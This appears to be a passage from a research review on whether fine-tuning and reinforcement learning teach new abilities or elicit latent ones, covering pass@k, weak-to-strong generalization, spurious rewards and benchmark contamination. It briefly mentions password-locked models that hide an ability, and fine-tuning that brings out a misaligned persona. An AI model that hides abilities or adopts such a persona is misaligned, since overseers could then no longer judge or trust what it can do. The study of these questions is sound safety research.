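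The result also depends on the prompt and the length limit. In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026), adding instructions to the prompt raised the pass@256 of an untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model from 0.512 to 0.544, while reinforcement learning lowered it to 0.483. For a 4-billion-parameter model that started at 0.633, the instructions lowered pass@256 to 0.558, and training raised it slightly, to 0.642. Before training, 21.6% of the larger model's answers ran past the length limit, compared with 1.2% afterward, so some of the apparent increase in the problems it could solve may come from more answers finishing within the limit.

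When the base model catches up on pass@k, the answer key has picked out its one good attempt, while the trained model has to find the answer without the key. Suppose the base model solves a new chemistry problem once in 1,000 attempts and the trained model solves it almost every time. Picking one candidate out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information. The answer key supplies those bits for the base model, but the trained model has to supply them itself. It may have learned during fine-tuning which approaches work, or it may already have had a way to tell from pretraining. The base model's one success doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

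Being able to check answers also matters for judging danger. An attacker who can automatically test whether malicious code works can use a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. Someone trying to make a nerve agent can't easily test 1,000 recipes, so training that makes the model give the right one first would add to the risk even if the base model could already write it.

A trained model that solves fewer problems overall may still have learned something. It could have learned a new method for ten problems and lost the ability to solve fifteen others, which would lower its pass@k. Researchers can detect this by comparing the models problem by problem. They should also sample the base model a second time, because some problems will switch between solved and unsolved by chance.

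## Does a student that beats its weak teacher already know the answer?

A model fine-tuned on correct answers may learn something from them. The weak-to-strong experiment seems to rule this out for some questions. If the chemistry model trains on labels from a small model that scores 55%, and then scores 70% itself, it must be getting some questions right that its teacher would get wrong. Burns and colleagues infer that such a student already had the knowledge.

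But a student can also beat its teacher by averaging out the teacher's mistakes. Suppose a teacher answers yes-or-no questions, and each answer has an independent 70% chance of being right. If 25 of the questions ask in different words whether sodium reacts with water, a student that learns one answer for all of them is in effect taking a majority vote. The chance that at least 13 of the 25 labels are right is

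Σ C(25, *i*) × 0.7^*i* × 0.3^(25 − *i*), for *i* from 13 to 25

or about 98%. The student has to recognize that the questions belong together, but it doesn't have to know the answer beforehand.

### Random and systematic errors

In *Transcendence* (2024), a model learned chess from games by players up to a certain skill level and reached a higher rating than any of them. It did so only at low temperature, a setting that makes a model strongly favor its most likely move. Different players make different mistakes, so the most likely move works like the result of a vote. The paper also proves that a model can outperform a single player whose mistakes are uniformly random.

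*Student as an Inherent Denoiser of Noisy Teacher* (2023) reports a similar effect partway through training, when a student's predictions were better than some of the labels it was learning from. The effect was more noticeable when the teacher had labeled far more examples than it had been trained on.

A weak model's errors are often systematic, though. Suppose a small model has learned that heavier molecules boil at higher temperatures. In all 25 versions of the question, it will wrongly answer that hydrogen sulfide boils at a higher temperature than water, so a majority vote will be wrong too.

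Burns and colleagues tested the difference between random and systematic errors with probes on a GPT-4-family model's activations for science questions. The teacher could read only some of the activations, while the student could read all of them and so could copy the teacher's mistakes exactly. The student barely improved on this teacher. It did much better than its labels when they had the same accuracy but random errors. The researchers then added random errors to the labels of a teacher that read 300 activations. The student recovered roughly that teacher's original accuracy, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

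Models also learn realistic errors sooner than simulated ones. *NoiseBench* (2024) found that models trained to find names in text immediately memorized mistakes made by crowd workers and language models, but took longer to memorize simulated mistakes.

Averaging is therefore a weaker explanation when the teacher is a small language model, but it can still account for part of the gain. When the small model is almost undecided, slight differences in wording may change its answer, and those errors would be close to random.

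### Random errors at the same rate

To measure how much the kind of error matters, Burns and colleagues replaced the weak model's labels with correct ones on three datasets, then flipped enough of them to match the weak model's error rate. In one version they flipped labels at random. In others they flipped the labels of the longest or shortest questions, or of the questions that were hardest or easiest for a strong model.

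Students recovered widely varying shares of the gap, even though every set of labels was equally accurate. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training without learning the errors. With the weak model's own errors, they often improved at first and then began to copy them. They copied the errors on the longest questions much sooner.

If the student already knew the answers and needed the labels only to show it which task to do, the pattern of errors shouldn't have mattered so much. But a student that knows the answers can still learn to imitate its teacher. In another experiment, Burns and colleagues added the weak model's answer to each prompt, which made copying trivial. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. The students had the same pretraining as before, so failing to beat a teacher doesn't show that a student lacks the knowledge.

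Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them. This fits elicitation, since a larger model is more likely to know the right answer already. It may also be better at recognizing which questions belong together, which would help it average out the teacher's errors.

### What the ceiling assumes

PGR's ceiling is the large model's score after training on correct labels. Burns and colleagues describe it as the score the model gets when it applies its full capabilities. That description assumes that the correct labels taught the model nothing new.

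Suppose correct labels raise the chemistry model from 40% to 85%, with 30 points coming from elicitation and 15 from new chemistry. If the weak teacher scores 55%, a student that reaches 70% on its labels could be using everything it already knew, but its PGR would be only 0.5. Another student might reach 85% because it also learned new chemistry from the teacher's correct labels. Its PGR would be 1, which would overstate what it knew before training.

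The ceiling can also change while the base model stays the same, so no single ceiling score represents what the base model knew. To predict which chatbot reply people prefer, Burns and colleagues first trained the large model on the text of the conversations, without the human ratings. This raised both the ceiling and the student's score, and PGR improved by roughly 10–20% even against the higher ceiling.

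The assumption that the student already knows the answer is more plausible for the largest models on many language tasks. Giving them five correct examples in the prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning, and five examples can't teach much. Prompting worked poorly for most smaller models, so fine-tuning may have taught them more.

Researchers should also report how well the student did before any fine-tuning, which PGR leaves out. On chess puzzles, some students with very weak teachers scored lower than they had before fine-tuning. Such a student can still beat its teacher, and so have a positive PGR, even though training on the teacher's labels made it worse. The evidence that it already knew more than its teacher is its score before fine-tuning, not its PGR.

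### What the theories require

Several theories explain when a student will beat its teacher, and most of them assume that it has useful prior knowledge. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, start with a student whose pretraining has given it a fixed representation, a way of turning each input into a list of numbers. They assume that some simple function of those numbers, such as a weighted sum, gives the right answer. Fine-tuning then chooses the function that comes closest to the teacher's labels. With errors measured as average squared differences, they prove that

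student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

where the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the teacher's. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20.

The proof uses a version of Pythagoras's theorem. The functions available to the student form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two of them is also in the set. Training picks the point in the set closest to the teacher. The true function is also in the set, so the lines from that point to the teacher and to the true function meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees.

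The misfit is the part of the teacher's labels that the student can't reproduce, and pretraining is only one possible reason for it. If the truth is a straight line and the teacher's errors are wiggles around it, a student that can only fit straight lines will beat the teacher without any pretraining. Random errors are an extreme case of this, so the same inequality applies whether the student beats the teacher by averaging out errors or by using prior knowledge.

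It also implies that a student must disagree with its teacher to improve on it. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a related limit for classification. The student's improvement can't exceed a constant times the square root of its disagreement with the teacher.

*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the strong model already contains a set of concepts, such as different personas, and that the target is one of them or a mixture of them. The weak labels show which concept to use. Ordinary fine-tuning copies any systematic bias in the labels. If they are only noisy, it can average out the noise, though it learns less efficiently than it would from correct labels.

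Their alternative is to put some weak examples in the strong model's prompt, have it write new answers to the other questions, and train it on those answers. In one example, the weak model Falcon 7B answered questions in the style of a pirate and said that John Wayne played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. GPT-3.5, given other pirate examples, kept the style but correctly named Paul Newman. Averaging "John Wayne" labels would never produce "Paul Newman", so the name must have come from what GPT-3.5 already knew. Open-ended answers can therefore be better evidence of prior knowledge than yes-or-no labels.

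Awano and Suzuki assume less, since their student starts with only the region that contains the relevant feature and learns the exact direction in training. They also assume that nearly all the inputs the student generates for its training lie in that region. The teacher's errors still limit how closely the student can match the true direction. Their theorem doesn't show that the student does better than the teacher on the task the teacher labeled. They say the student surpasses its teacher because it learns that task while keeping other abilities that the specialized teacher lacks.

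A student can beat its teacher without any prior knowledge. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies two-layer networks with random features, in which training adjusts only the output layer. The student's only advantage is that it is wider than the teacher. For a certain kind of smooth target, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to a hundredth. The gain depends on when training stops and can disappear.

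Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, find that both explanations can hold in a regression model. A student can correct a teacher that was trained with too weak a penalty on large weights. If the teacher's penalty was ideal, the student can beat the teacher only if pretraining gave the student features better suited to the task.

| Theory | What the student starts with | Is prior knowledge assumed or derived? |
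|---|---|---|
| Charikar and colleagues | A representation from which a simple function gives the right answer | Assumed |
| Somerstep and colleagues | The target concept, among others | Assumed |
| Awano and Suzuki | A region containing the relevant feature | Region assumed, exact direction learned in training |
| Oliveira and Paquette | A wide network with random features | None needed |

### Separating the explanations

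Three changes to the experiment would help separate averaging from prior knowledge.

| Change | If the student averages out errors | If the student already knew |
|---|---|---|
| Use an equally large student without the relevant pretraining | It still beats the teacher | It no longer beats the teacher |
| Replace the teacher's errors with random ones at the same rate | The gain grows considerably | The gain changes little, unless the student was copying errors |
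| Use far fewer labels | The gain mostly disappears | Most of the gain remains |

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) came close to making the first change. They took 154 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, and trained each on a smaller model's judgments of which replies were more helpful or harmless. The earliest checkpoints failed to beat their teachers, but later ones beat theirs, and the gain eventually leveled off. All the students in a family were the same size, so size alone can't explain the gain.

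But an early copy can barely process English, so it lacks much more than knowledge of which replies are helpful. The researchers also trained only a linear layer on top of each frozen model, so a student could not learn new features. They found that a probe's accuracy on correct labels closely predicted how well students did on weak ones. This is partly expected, because both scores come from linear classifiers built on the same model. A better comparison would use controlled pretraining to produce a student that processes English just as well but has never seen the relevant chemistry.

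In a small simulation, Charikar and colleagues cut the pretraining data from 20,000 examples to 1,250, and an eight-layer student no longer beat its two-layer teacher. The student learned a worse representation than the teacher, and was less accurate than the teacher after training on its labels.

Pretraining and averaging can also work together. Burns and colleagues trained probes on DINO, a vision model that had learned from images without labels, using flawed labels from AlexNet, an older network. The probes recovered about 40% to 60% of the gap. The training set had 40,000 images from 1,000 categories, or about 40 per category. If pretraining had already taught DINO to represent pictures of the same dog breed similarly, a probe could average out the errors in that breed's 40 or so labels and learn its correct name.

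Students with much weaker teachers often performed best well before the end of a single pass through the chatbot data, and further labels made them worse. The early labels may have brought out what the students already knew, and the later ones may have taught them the teacher's errors. But the random-feature students also have to stop training at the right time, so an early peak doesn't prove prior knowledge.

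A very small set of labels would be more informative. If 20 labels cover 20 unrelated topics, the student has one label per topic, so it can't average labels within a topic. Mallen and Belrose varied the number and accuracy of labels, but they were looking for the best way to spend a labeling budget.

A developer would learn more by varying both the label errors and the pretraining in one experiment. Burns and colleagues compared random and systematic errors only in pretrained students, while Yao and colleagues varied pretraining but used only a weak model's labels. A developer could train the chemistry model and an equally large model that lacks the chemistry on labels with random errors and on labels with systematic ones. If both models beat the teacher when its errors are random, but only the chemistry model does so when they are systematic, averaging would explain the first result and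 prior knowledge would better explain the second.

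## Is the distinction well defined?

To say whether fine-tuning taught an ability or elicited it, researchers have to decide whether the base model already had it. There are two simple arguments that this question has no useful answer.

The first is that the model could already produce every output before fine-tuning. A language model gives every possible next token a probability above zero, so it gives some probability to every text up to its maximum output length. The chemistry model could therefore, in principle, have answered every question perfectly before fine-tuning. On this view, fine-tuning only makes existing outputs more likely, so every gain is elicitation.

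The opposite argument is that every gain from fine-tuning is newly taught, because fine-tuning changes the weights. The model that scores 85% is a different model from the one that scored 40%, and no earlier model gave exactly the same probabilities.

Both arguments have implausible consequences. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) describes an imaginary model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. If it chooses among 100,000 tokens, it has a 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰ chance of writing a particular 100-token solution. If any chance above zero were enough to have an ability, UNIFORM would have every ability a language model can have. As for the second argument, a developer could fine-tune the chemistry model on questions it already answers reliably, which would change the weights without teaching the model any chemistry.

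### Setting a budget

The main repair is to count an ability as present if the base model can show it within a stated budget. Li and Liu call the set of behaviors a model can practically produce its accessible support. Training is elicitation if it makes behaviors in this set more reliable, and creation (their word for teaching) if it brings new behaviors into the set. They describe four regimes:

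| Base model's behavior | Chemistry example | What improves it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable: ordinary sampling produces it | It knows the answer but often uses the wrong format | Demonstrations or preferences | Elicitation |
| Rare: it appears only in many attempts | It solves a hard problem once in 200 attempts | Selecting and rewarding the successes | Elicitation |
| Behind barriers: it needs a series of unlikely steps | It loses its way in a 20-step calculation | Search, rewards for single steps, or tools | Creation |
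| Unsupported: the model has no way to reach it | It has no data on a newly discovered compound | New information or a different model | Creation |

Rare behavior is the easiest to mistake for something new, because rewarding it can raise a score sharply. Li and Liu point out that when reinforcement learning beats SFT on ordinary demonstrations, the reason may only be that the demonstrations lacked the rare successes. They recommend comparing reinforcement learning with SFT on successes that a checker or a search has selected.

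Whether an ability counts as new can depend on how many times the base model is sampled. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, give the example of a problem with five steps, each of which the model gets right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem in 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, of attempts. They expect no successes in 128 attempts, though the chance of at least one is about 27%. With 1,000 attempts, that chance rises to 91%. If training then makes the model reliable, a developer who had sampled the base model 128 times would probably conclude that the ability was new, while one who had sampled it 1,000 times would probably conclude that training had elicited it.

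The distinction is still meaningful if it depends on the prompt and the number of attempts. Water boils at 100 °C at sea level and at about 70 °C on top of Mount Everest, but its boiling point is well defined once the pressure is known. In the same way, "the base model can solve this within 1,000 attempts, using this prompt" is a definite claim.

Deciding what the budget should include is harder. Suppose the problem has 20 steps instead of five. Sampling complete solutions would take about 29 billion attempts on average. If a program can check each step and keep the correct ones, the base model can solve the problem without any training in about 67 attempts at single steps. Li and Liu include search in the budget that defines accessible support, but they also list it among the ways to expand that support, so a solution found by search could count as either already accessible or new. They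 also include optimization in the budget, and anything a fine-tuning run achieves is reachable with that much optimization.

The unsupported regime has a similar problem. Formally, it requires a probability of exactly zero, which a language model's output layer doesn't assign. It makes more sense to read it as "far beyond any realistic budget", but then it differs only in degree from behavior behind barriers. Li and Liu present accessible support as a diagnostic concept with no single correct measurement.

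### Replacing the categories with a quantity

If the answer depends on the budget, researchers could report how large a budget the model needs instead of classifying the change as elicitation or teaching. They could measure the budget in samples, bits of information from the labels, or the length of the shortest program that does the task. For example, if training raises the success rate on each of the five steps from 30% to 70%, the average number of samples needed to solve the problem falls from about 411 to about six.

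But a quantity has no natural threshold where elicitation ends. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no cutoff for superficial adaptation because they see no principled way to choose one. A program's length also depends partly on the choice of programming language. Switching languages can add a constant to the length, which matters little for a program of several megabytes but could matter a lot for one of 500 bytes.

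Wang and colleagues count a model as lacking the capability to solve a problem if its success rate is below about 2.3%, and as having it if the rate is at least 12.5%. The upper threshold means one expected success in eight attempts. The lower one comes from a statistical rule of thumb that after zero successes in *n* attempts, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*. They used 128 attempts, which gives 2.3%. With 2,000 attempts, the same rule would put the threshold at 0.15%, and the five-step problem would no longer count as one the model can't solve.

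Any such cutoff also treats similar cases differently. In one experiment, a problem that goes from 0 to 16 correct answers out of 128 counts as a new capability, while one that goes from 1 to 128 doesn't.

A natural threshold might still exist if real cases fell into two separate groups. Donoway and colleagues suggest that they do, since EDL followed different patterns in elicitation and teaching, but the difference may reflect the choice of tasks. Researchers could repeat the experiment in which practice on a related skill turned teaching into elicitation, using a tenth or a hundredth of the practice. If the measurements moved smoothly from one pattern to the other, there would be no natural threshold.

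### When does a model have an ability?

One traditional view in philosophy is that a person can do something when they would succeed if they tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this view to language models. On their account, a model has an ability if there are conditions, such as a suitable prompt, in which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries".

Calling an output a try doesn't assume that the model has intentions. An output counts as a try if the best explanation for it is that it was directed at the task. For example, if a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", researchers can change 23 to 24 and see whether the answer changes, then reword the original question and see whether the answer stays the same. A model told to answer 57 to everything fails the first check, even though 57 is the right answer to the original question.

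Suppose the chemistry model scores 40% only because it attempts half the questions. Harding and Sharadin would count only the attempts, and 80% of those are correct. If that is reliable enough, the base model can do the chemistry. After fine-tuning, the model attempts every question and gets 85% right. Attempting every question would by itself have raised the score to 80%, so at most 5 of the 45 points gained came from teaching. Even those 5 might be elicitation, because a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning can raise the accuracy of a model's attempts without changing its weights.

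The account also explains how a model can refuse to do something it is able to do. Harding and Sharadin argue that training on human preferences makes a model try to write hate speech less often but mostly leaves the ability in place. They admit that if this training worked perfectly, so that no prompt could ever get the model to try, it would seem odd to say that the model still had the ability. One possible fix is to require that the action be "practically available" to the model, which they measure by how likely the model is to perform it. This again leaves open how likely the action must be.

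They accept that fine-tuning produces a different model, and see no difference in kind between fine-tuning and training a new model that starts from the old weights. But they don't conclude that all the new model's abilities are new. If fine-tuning produces an ability with very little computing power compared with the original training, that is indirect evidence that the earlier model already had it. They suggest using the amount of computing power to measure how hard the ability was to elicit.

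### Combining two abilities

The hardest case for any definition is a model that can compute *f* and *g* separately but can compute *f*(*g*(*x*)) only after reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues call this a new skill.

One could reply that training added only an instruction to apply *g* and then apply *f* to the result. A user could have got the same answer from the base model by asking two questions and copying the first answer into the second question. And if every new combination counted as a new ability, a model would gain one each time it added two numbers it had never seen together.

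But choosing and ordering the parts also takes skill. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* gives the example of software agents that can look up the weather or change a calendar. To move a picnic because of rain, an agent has to use the forecast to decide how to change the calendar. If combining old parts never counted as new, hardly anything would, since every computer program is a combination of elementary operations.

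Wang and colleagues accept part of each argument. They describe reinforcement learning as an "amplifier" of single steps that becomes a "creator" of whole solutions. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single operations in four artificial systems, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. One system represents movements along a line in base 7, with letters for digits. FWD(ad) + BACK(ef) means 3 − 33, so the answer is BACK(ec), or −30.

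Of the problems that the original models had failed 128 times, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least 12.5% after training. The training included no combined problems, so the gain probably came from doing single steps more reliably. But the average reward for single operations started near zero, so the models may at first have been unable to do them, or may not have known the answer format.

Errors in the individual steps can't explain every failure to combine skills. A model that gets *f* and *g* right 99% of the time should get *f*(*g*(*x*)) right about 98% of the time if its errors are independent. Yet two of Qu's models performed both operations perfectly and never solved a test problem that combined them, and the model in *Select and Improve* needed some combined examples before reinforcement learning helped. These models seem to lack a way to combine the skills, so that ability is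 a good candidate for something training has to teach.

In another definition, from Jain and colleagues, a model has a capability if a linear readout from one of its layers gives the right output for every input in a chosen domain. The domain matters. An 8-bit adder, for example, can add only numbers that fit in 8 bits. The table applies the definitions to a model that is reliable at *f* and *g* but fails every attempt at *f*(*g*(*x*)) before training.

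| What counts as already having the ability | Verdict on learning *f*(*g*(*x*)) |
|---|---|
| Any probability above zero | Elicitation |
| At least one success within a fixed number of attempts | Teaching, though a larger number might reverse this |
| Needing few bits from the labels | Elicitation if a few examples are enough |
| Needing only a short program | Elicitation, since a short program can ask the model for *g*(*x*) and then for *f* of the result |
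| A linear readout that gives the right output | Teaching, unless some layer already represents *f*(*g*(*x*)) in this way |
| Reliable success when the model tries | Teaching, unless some prompt makes it succeed reliably |

Whether the program that asks two questions shows an ability of the base model depends on what counts as part of the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues would count it as a short program that uses the base model. Harding and Sharadin suggest treating a complex chain of model calls as a new model, so such a chain's success wouldn't show that the original model had the ability.

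They would also want to know why the original model failed. When the model in Yuan and colleagues' experiment ignored the nesting, its answers arguably weren't attempts at the combined problem, so they wouldn't be evidence that it lacked the ability to solve it. But if it hardly ever attempted the problem, there would be little evidence that it had the ability either.

### Useful without being sharp

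Cognitive scientists make a related distinction between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does). Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of babies, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. Yet they look longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, which suggests they expect unsupported objects to fall. Poor control of their hands may have hidden what they knew. Firestone notes that researchers still debate the distinction's theoretical status, but considers it clearly useful in cases like this.

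The same is true of elicitation and teaching. A password-locked model has the ability its password unlocks, and a model can't have learned about a news event before it happened. A definition that gets these cases right can help researchers test their methods, even if it leaves some combinations of skills undecided.

However, the comparison with babies is limited, because fine-tuning can teach a model what the researchers are testing for, whereas watching a floating object doesn't teach a baby about gravity. Another of Firestone's examples is closer. Researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky because his vocal tract might have been all that kept him from using language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. If he had, he would have shown that a chimpanzee could learn a language, but he wouldn't have known one beforehand. A model's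 success after fine-tuning can likewise show an ability to learn.

Where no natural boundary exists, researchers can choose one to suit their purpose. Harding and Sharadin note that for a harmful ability such as producing hate speech, even one situation in which the model does it may be a concern. If an attacker can run 1,000 attempts and check them automatically, a safety evaluator should assume the base model can already solve the five-step problem. A student who asks once and can't check the answer could reasonably say that the model can't solve it.

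## Why do the tests disagree about the same training run?

Each test relies on its own definition of elicitation, so two tests can give opposite results for the same training. The best example is RLVR on mathematics with Qwen models, because researchers have tried most of the tests on it.

| Test | Qwen model | Result | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label count | 2.5-Math-1.5B | One problem raised the MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%, as did 1,209 problems | Elicitation |
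| Trained parameters | 2.5-Math-7B | Training 392 numbers raised the MATH-500 score from 63.6% to 74.8%, and training every weight raised it to 80.2% | Elicitation of about two-thirds of the gain |
| Repeated sampling | 2.5-7B | The share of new problems solved within 256 attempts fell from 69.1% to 63.9% | Elicitation |
| Repeated sampling, with the reasoning checked | 2.5-32B | The trained model stayed ahead on the AIME, even with 1,024 attempts | Possible teaching |
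| Internal change | 2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Most of the change was in about ten features, many related to layout | Elicitation |

The parameter result comes from Morris and colleagues and the feature result from Du and colleagues. Four of the five results point to elicitation. The exception is the test in which a judge also checks the reasoning, which removes the base model's lucky answers. But the table covers five models and five training runs, so differences between the models may explain some of the disagreement.

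### Random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) complicated all of these results in *Spurious Rewards* by changing what the training rewarded. They started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| The correct answer to a single training problem | 26.0 |
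| A common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The gain from one correct example looks much less impressive when random rewards produced a gain of 21.4 points. Those rewards contained no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned any from them.

The effect rarely appeared outside the Qwen family. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models usually gained little from random or wrong rewards, or got worse, and training them on a single problem often failed too. Even Qwen benefited much less on the 2025 AIME, which came out after its training data ended. Correct rewards worked clearly better on that test, where the other rewards changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

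Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to over 95%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. The habit doesn't explain the whole gain, because rewarding wrong answers still improved MATH-500 scores when the researchers withheld rewards from answers containing code.

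Random rewards may strengthen a habit through clipping, a GRPO rule that stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved by a set fraction, such as 20%. Without clipping, random rewards should push the model in no particular direction, because GRPO scores each attempt against the average for the same problem. But a token that starts at 85% can fall to its lower limit of 68%, while it can never reach its upper limit of 102%. Clipping therefore restrains decreases in the probability of likely tokens more than increases, so common habits tend to grow.

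When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, the model didn't reliably improve, though some runs got better or worse by chance. In a 2026 revision of the paper, they write that the gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### Memorized answers that look like a skill

The model may also have seen the test problems before. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems and gave the right answer to 53.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen's figures dropped to 0% and 2%. This is strong evidence that Qwen's pretraining data included test problems, which is called contamination.

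Contamination can make memorized answers look like an elicited skill. Suppose the chemistry model's pretraining text included the test and its answer key, but the model doesn't recall the key when it sees a question in an exam format. Fine-tuning could get it to recall the answers, raising its score from 40% to 85%. This would take few labels and few trained parameters, and the base model would sometimes produce the right answers if sampled repeatedly. These results would correctly indicate that fine-tuning hadn't taught the model those answers, but the developer would be wrong to conclude that it knew chemistry, since it might still score 40% on a new exam.

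Wu and colleagues therefore generated arithmetic problems that the model couldn't have seen, with 5 or 10 steps each. Because an exact answer could have many decimal places, they gave partial credit for answers close to the right one. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B until it scored higher than the original model's best of 16 attempts. With random rewards, improvements were unstable and small at most, and rewarding errors made performance collapse.

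Repeated sampling suggests teaching on these problems, whereas on public benchmarks it usually suggests elicitation. But 16 attempts are few, and base models in other experiments often needed tens or hundreds to catch up. Wu and colleagues think training helped the model carry its accurate single steps into longer calculations, and the definitions differ on how to classify that kind of combination.

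Memorization doesn't fully explain Qwen's results on the older benchmarks. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answered correctly when they changed the numbers in familiar problems. Those changes would make a memorized answer wrong, although a memorized method could still work.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorization inside the model. After training with wrong rewards, Qwen got better at predicting the MATH-500 answers but worse at predicting the full text of the problems and answers. Llama and OLMo got worse at both. Yan and colleagues could also raise or lower Qwen's score on contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening particular neurons.

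Yan and colleagues' evidence is partly circular, because they treated questions that went from wrong to right during training as leaked. Minerva was one of their two main tests, but Wu and colleagues found that Qwen could complete only 0.37% of Minerva problems when given the first 60% of each. On LiveMathBench, Yan and colleagues found a small gain on the same questions whether rewards were correct, wrong or random. They suggest this came from better formatting and latent ability rather than memory.

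### Gains on new problems

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute that contamination is the main cause. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, they report gains from random rewards in Llama models as well as Qwen-Math and QwQ, and calculate that clipping alone gives too weak a signal to explain these gains. In their account, a stronger model produces fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce by accident, so random rewards do it less harm. However, their experiments mainly used MATH-500, and QwQ comes from the same developer as Qwen.

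Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided contamination by generating new grade-school problems. They gave the same amount of reinforcement learning to each of several copies of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its training.

| Copy of OLMo-2-7B | Score before | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in pretraining | Near zero | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
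| End of main pretraining | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Shortly afterward, after 5 billion more tokens of selected data | 13.5% | Large | 26.8 points |

The last random-reward result came from four of eight runs, which reached 59.0% to 77.5%. That was the largest average gain among the twelve copies tested from this later stage of training, and the worst copy lost an average of 11.8 points. Random rewards can therefore reveal a latent ability on new problems, but not reliably.

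Mao and colleagues then trained the last two copies on the same answers with the same random rewards. With one set of answers, the later copy gained an average of 13.7 points and the earlier copy gained 2.9. With another set, the average gains were 4.5 and 0.6. Both copies had the same lucky and unlucky rewards, so the difference must come from the starting models. This is evidence that Chen and colleagues' explanation is incomplete.

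In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced every training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. In one of 32 runs, the model's score on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. Meaningless questions and random rewards are unlikely to have taught the model arithmetic, so the rise is good evidence of elicitation. The researchers acknowledge that the model may only have learned to produce its answers more reliably.

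A small gain from random rewards is much weaker evidence that an ability is missing. The copy from the end of main pretraining gained 4.3 points from random rewards but 79.5 from correct ones. The correct rewards might have taught it arithmetic, or helped it use skills that random rewards failed to bring out. Mao and colleagues favor the second explanation but leave repeated sampling to future work. *Checking the Checkers*, a 2026 review, concludes that the cause of the Qwen gains remains open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. It also notes that the studies all support the warning that a test older than the model can make almost any reward look useful.

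### Four other cases

The tests also disagree outside mathematics. The table gives the usual reading of each result, even when that reading is wrong. A dash means the studies described so far didn't report a suitable measurement.

| Test | New fact | Count the model can't output | Emergent misalignment | Tool-using agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label count | Elicitation | – | Unclear | – |
| Trained parameters | Elicitation | Elicitation | Elicitation | – |
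| Reading activations before training | – | Elicitation | Elicitation | – |
| Repeated sampling | Teaching | – | – | Teaching |
| Breadth of change | – | – | Elicitation | Unclear |
| What changed | Teaching | Elicitation | Elicitation | Elicitation |

Tests fail most clearly on new facts. A single question and answer was often enough to teach Llama-3-8B about a news event, and a small adapter could store random codes. The usual rules would count both as elicitation, although the information was certainly new. Repeated sampling correctly classifies a fact as new when the model never produces it before training. Training parts of the network separately also works, since Kaplan and colleagues' model learned hardly any new facts when only its attention layers were trained.

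The count is the easiest case, because researchers could read it with a probe and a tiny change to the output table let the model use it. For emergent misalignment, the number of labeled examples doesn't settle the question, because researchers used thousands to produce the misalignment but only about 120 to reverse it. The other results mostly suggest that fine-tuning brought out a persona the model already had, though some of the change may be damage.

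### Two tests on one training run

Comparing tests on different models leaves open whether the models caused the disagreement. A few studies applied two measurements to the same run.

When Zhai and colleagues tested their search agent, repeated sampling suggested that its capability had expanded, while their analysis of its searches suggested a shift toward strategies it already used. Both results can be true, because making a rare strategy common also raises the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts.

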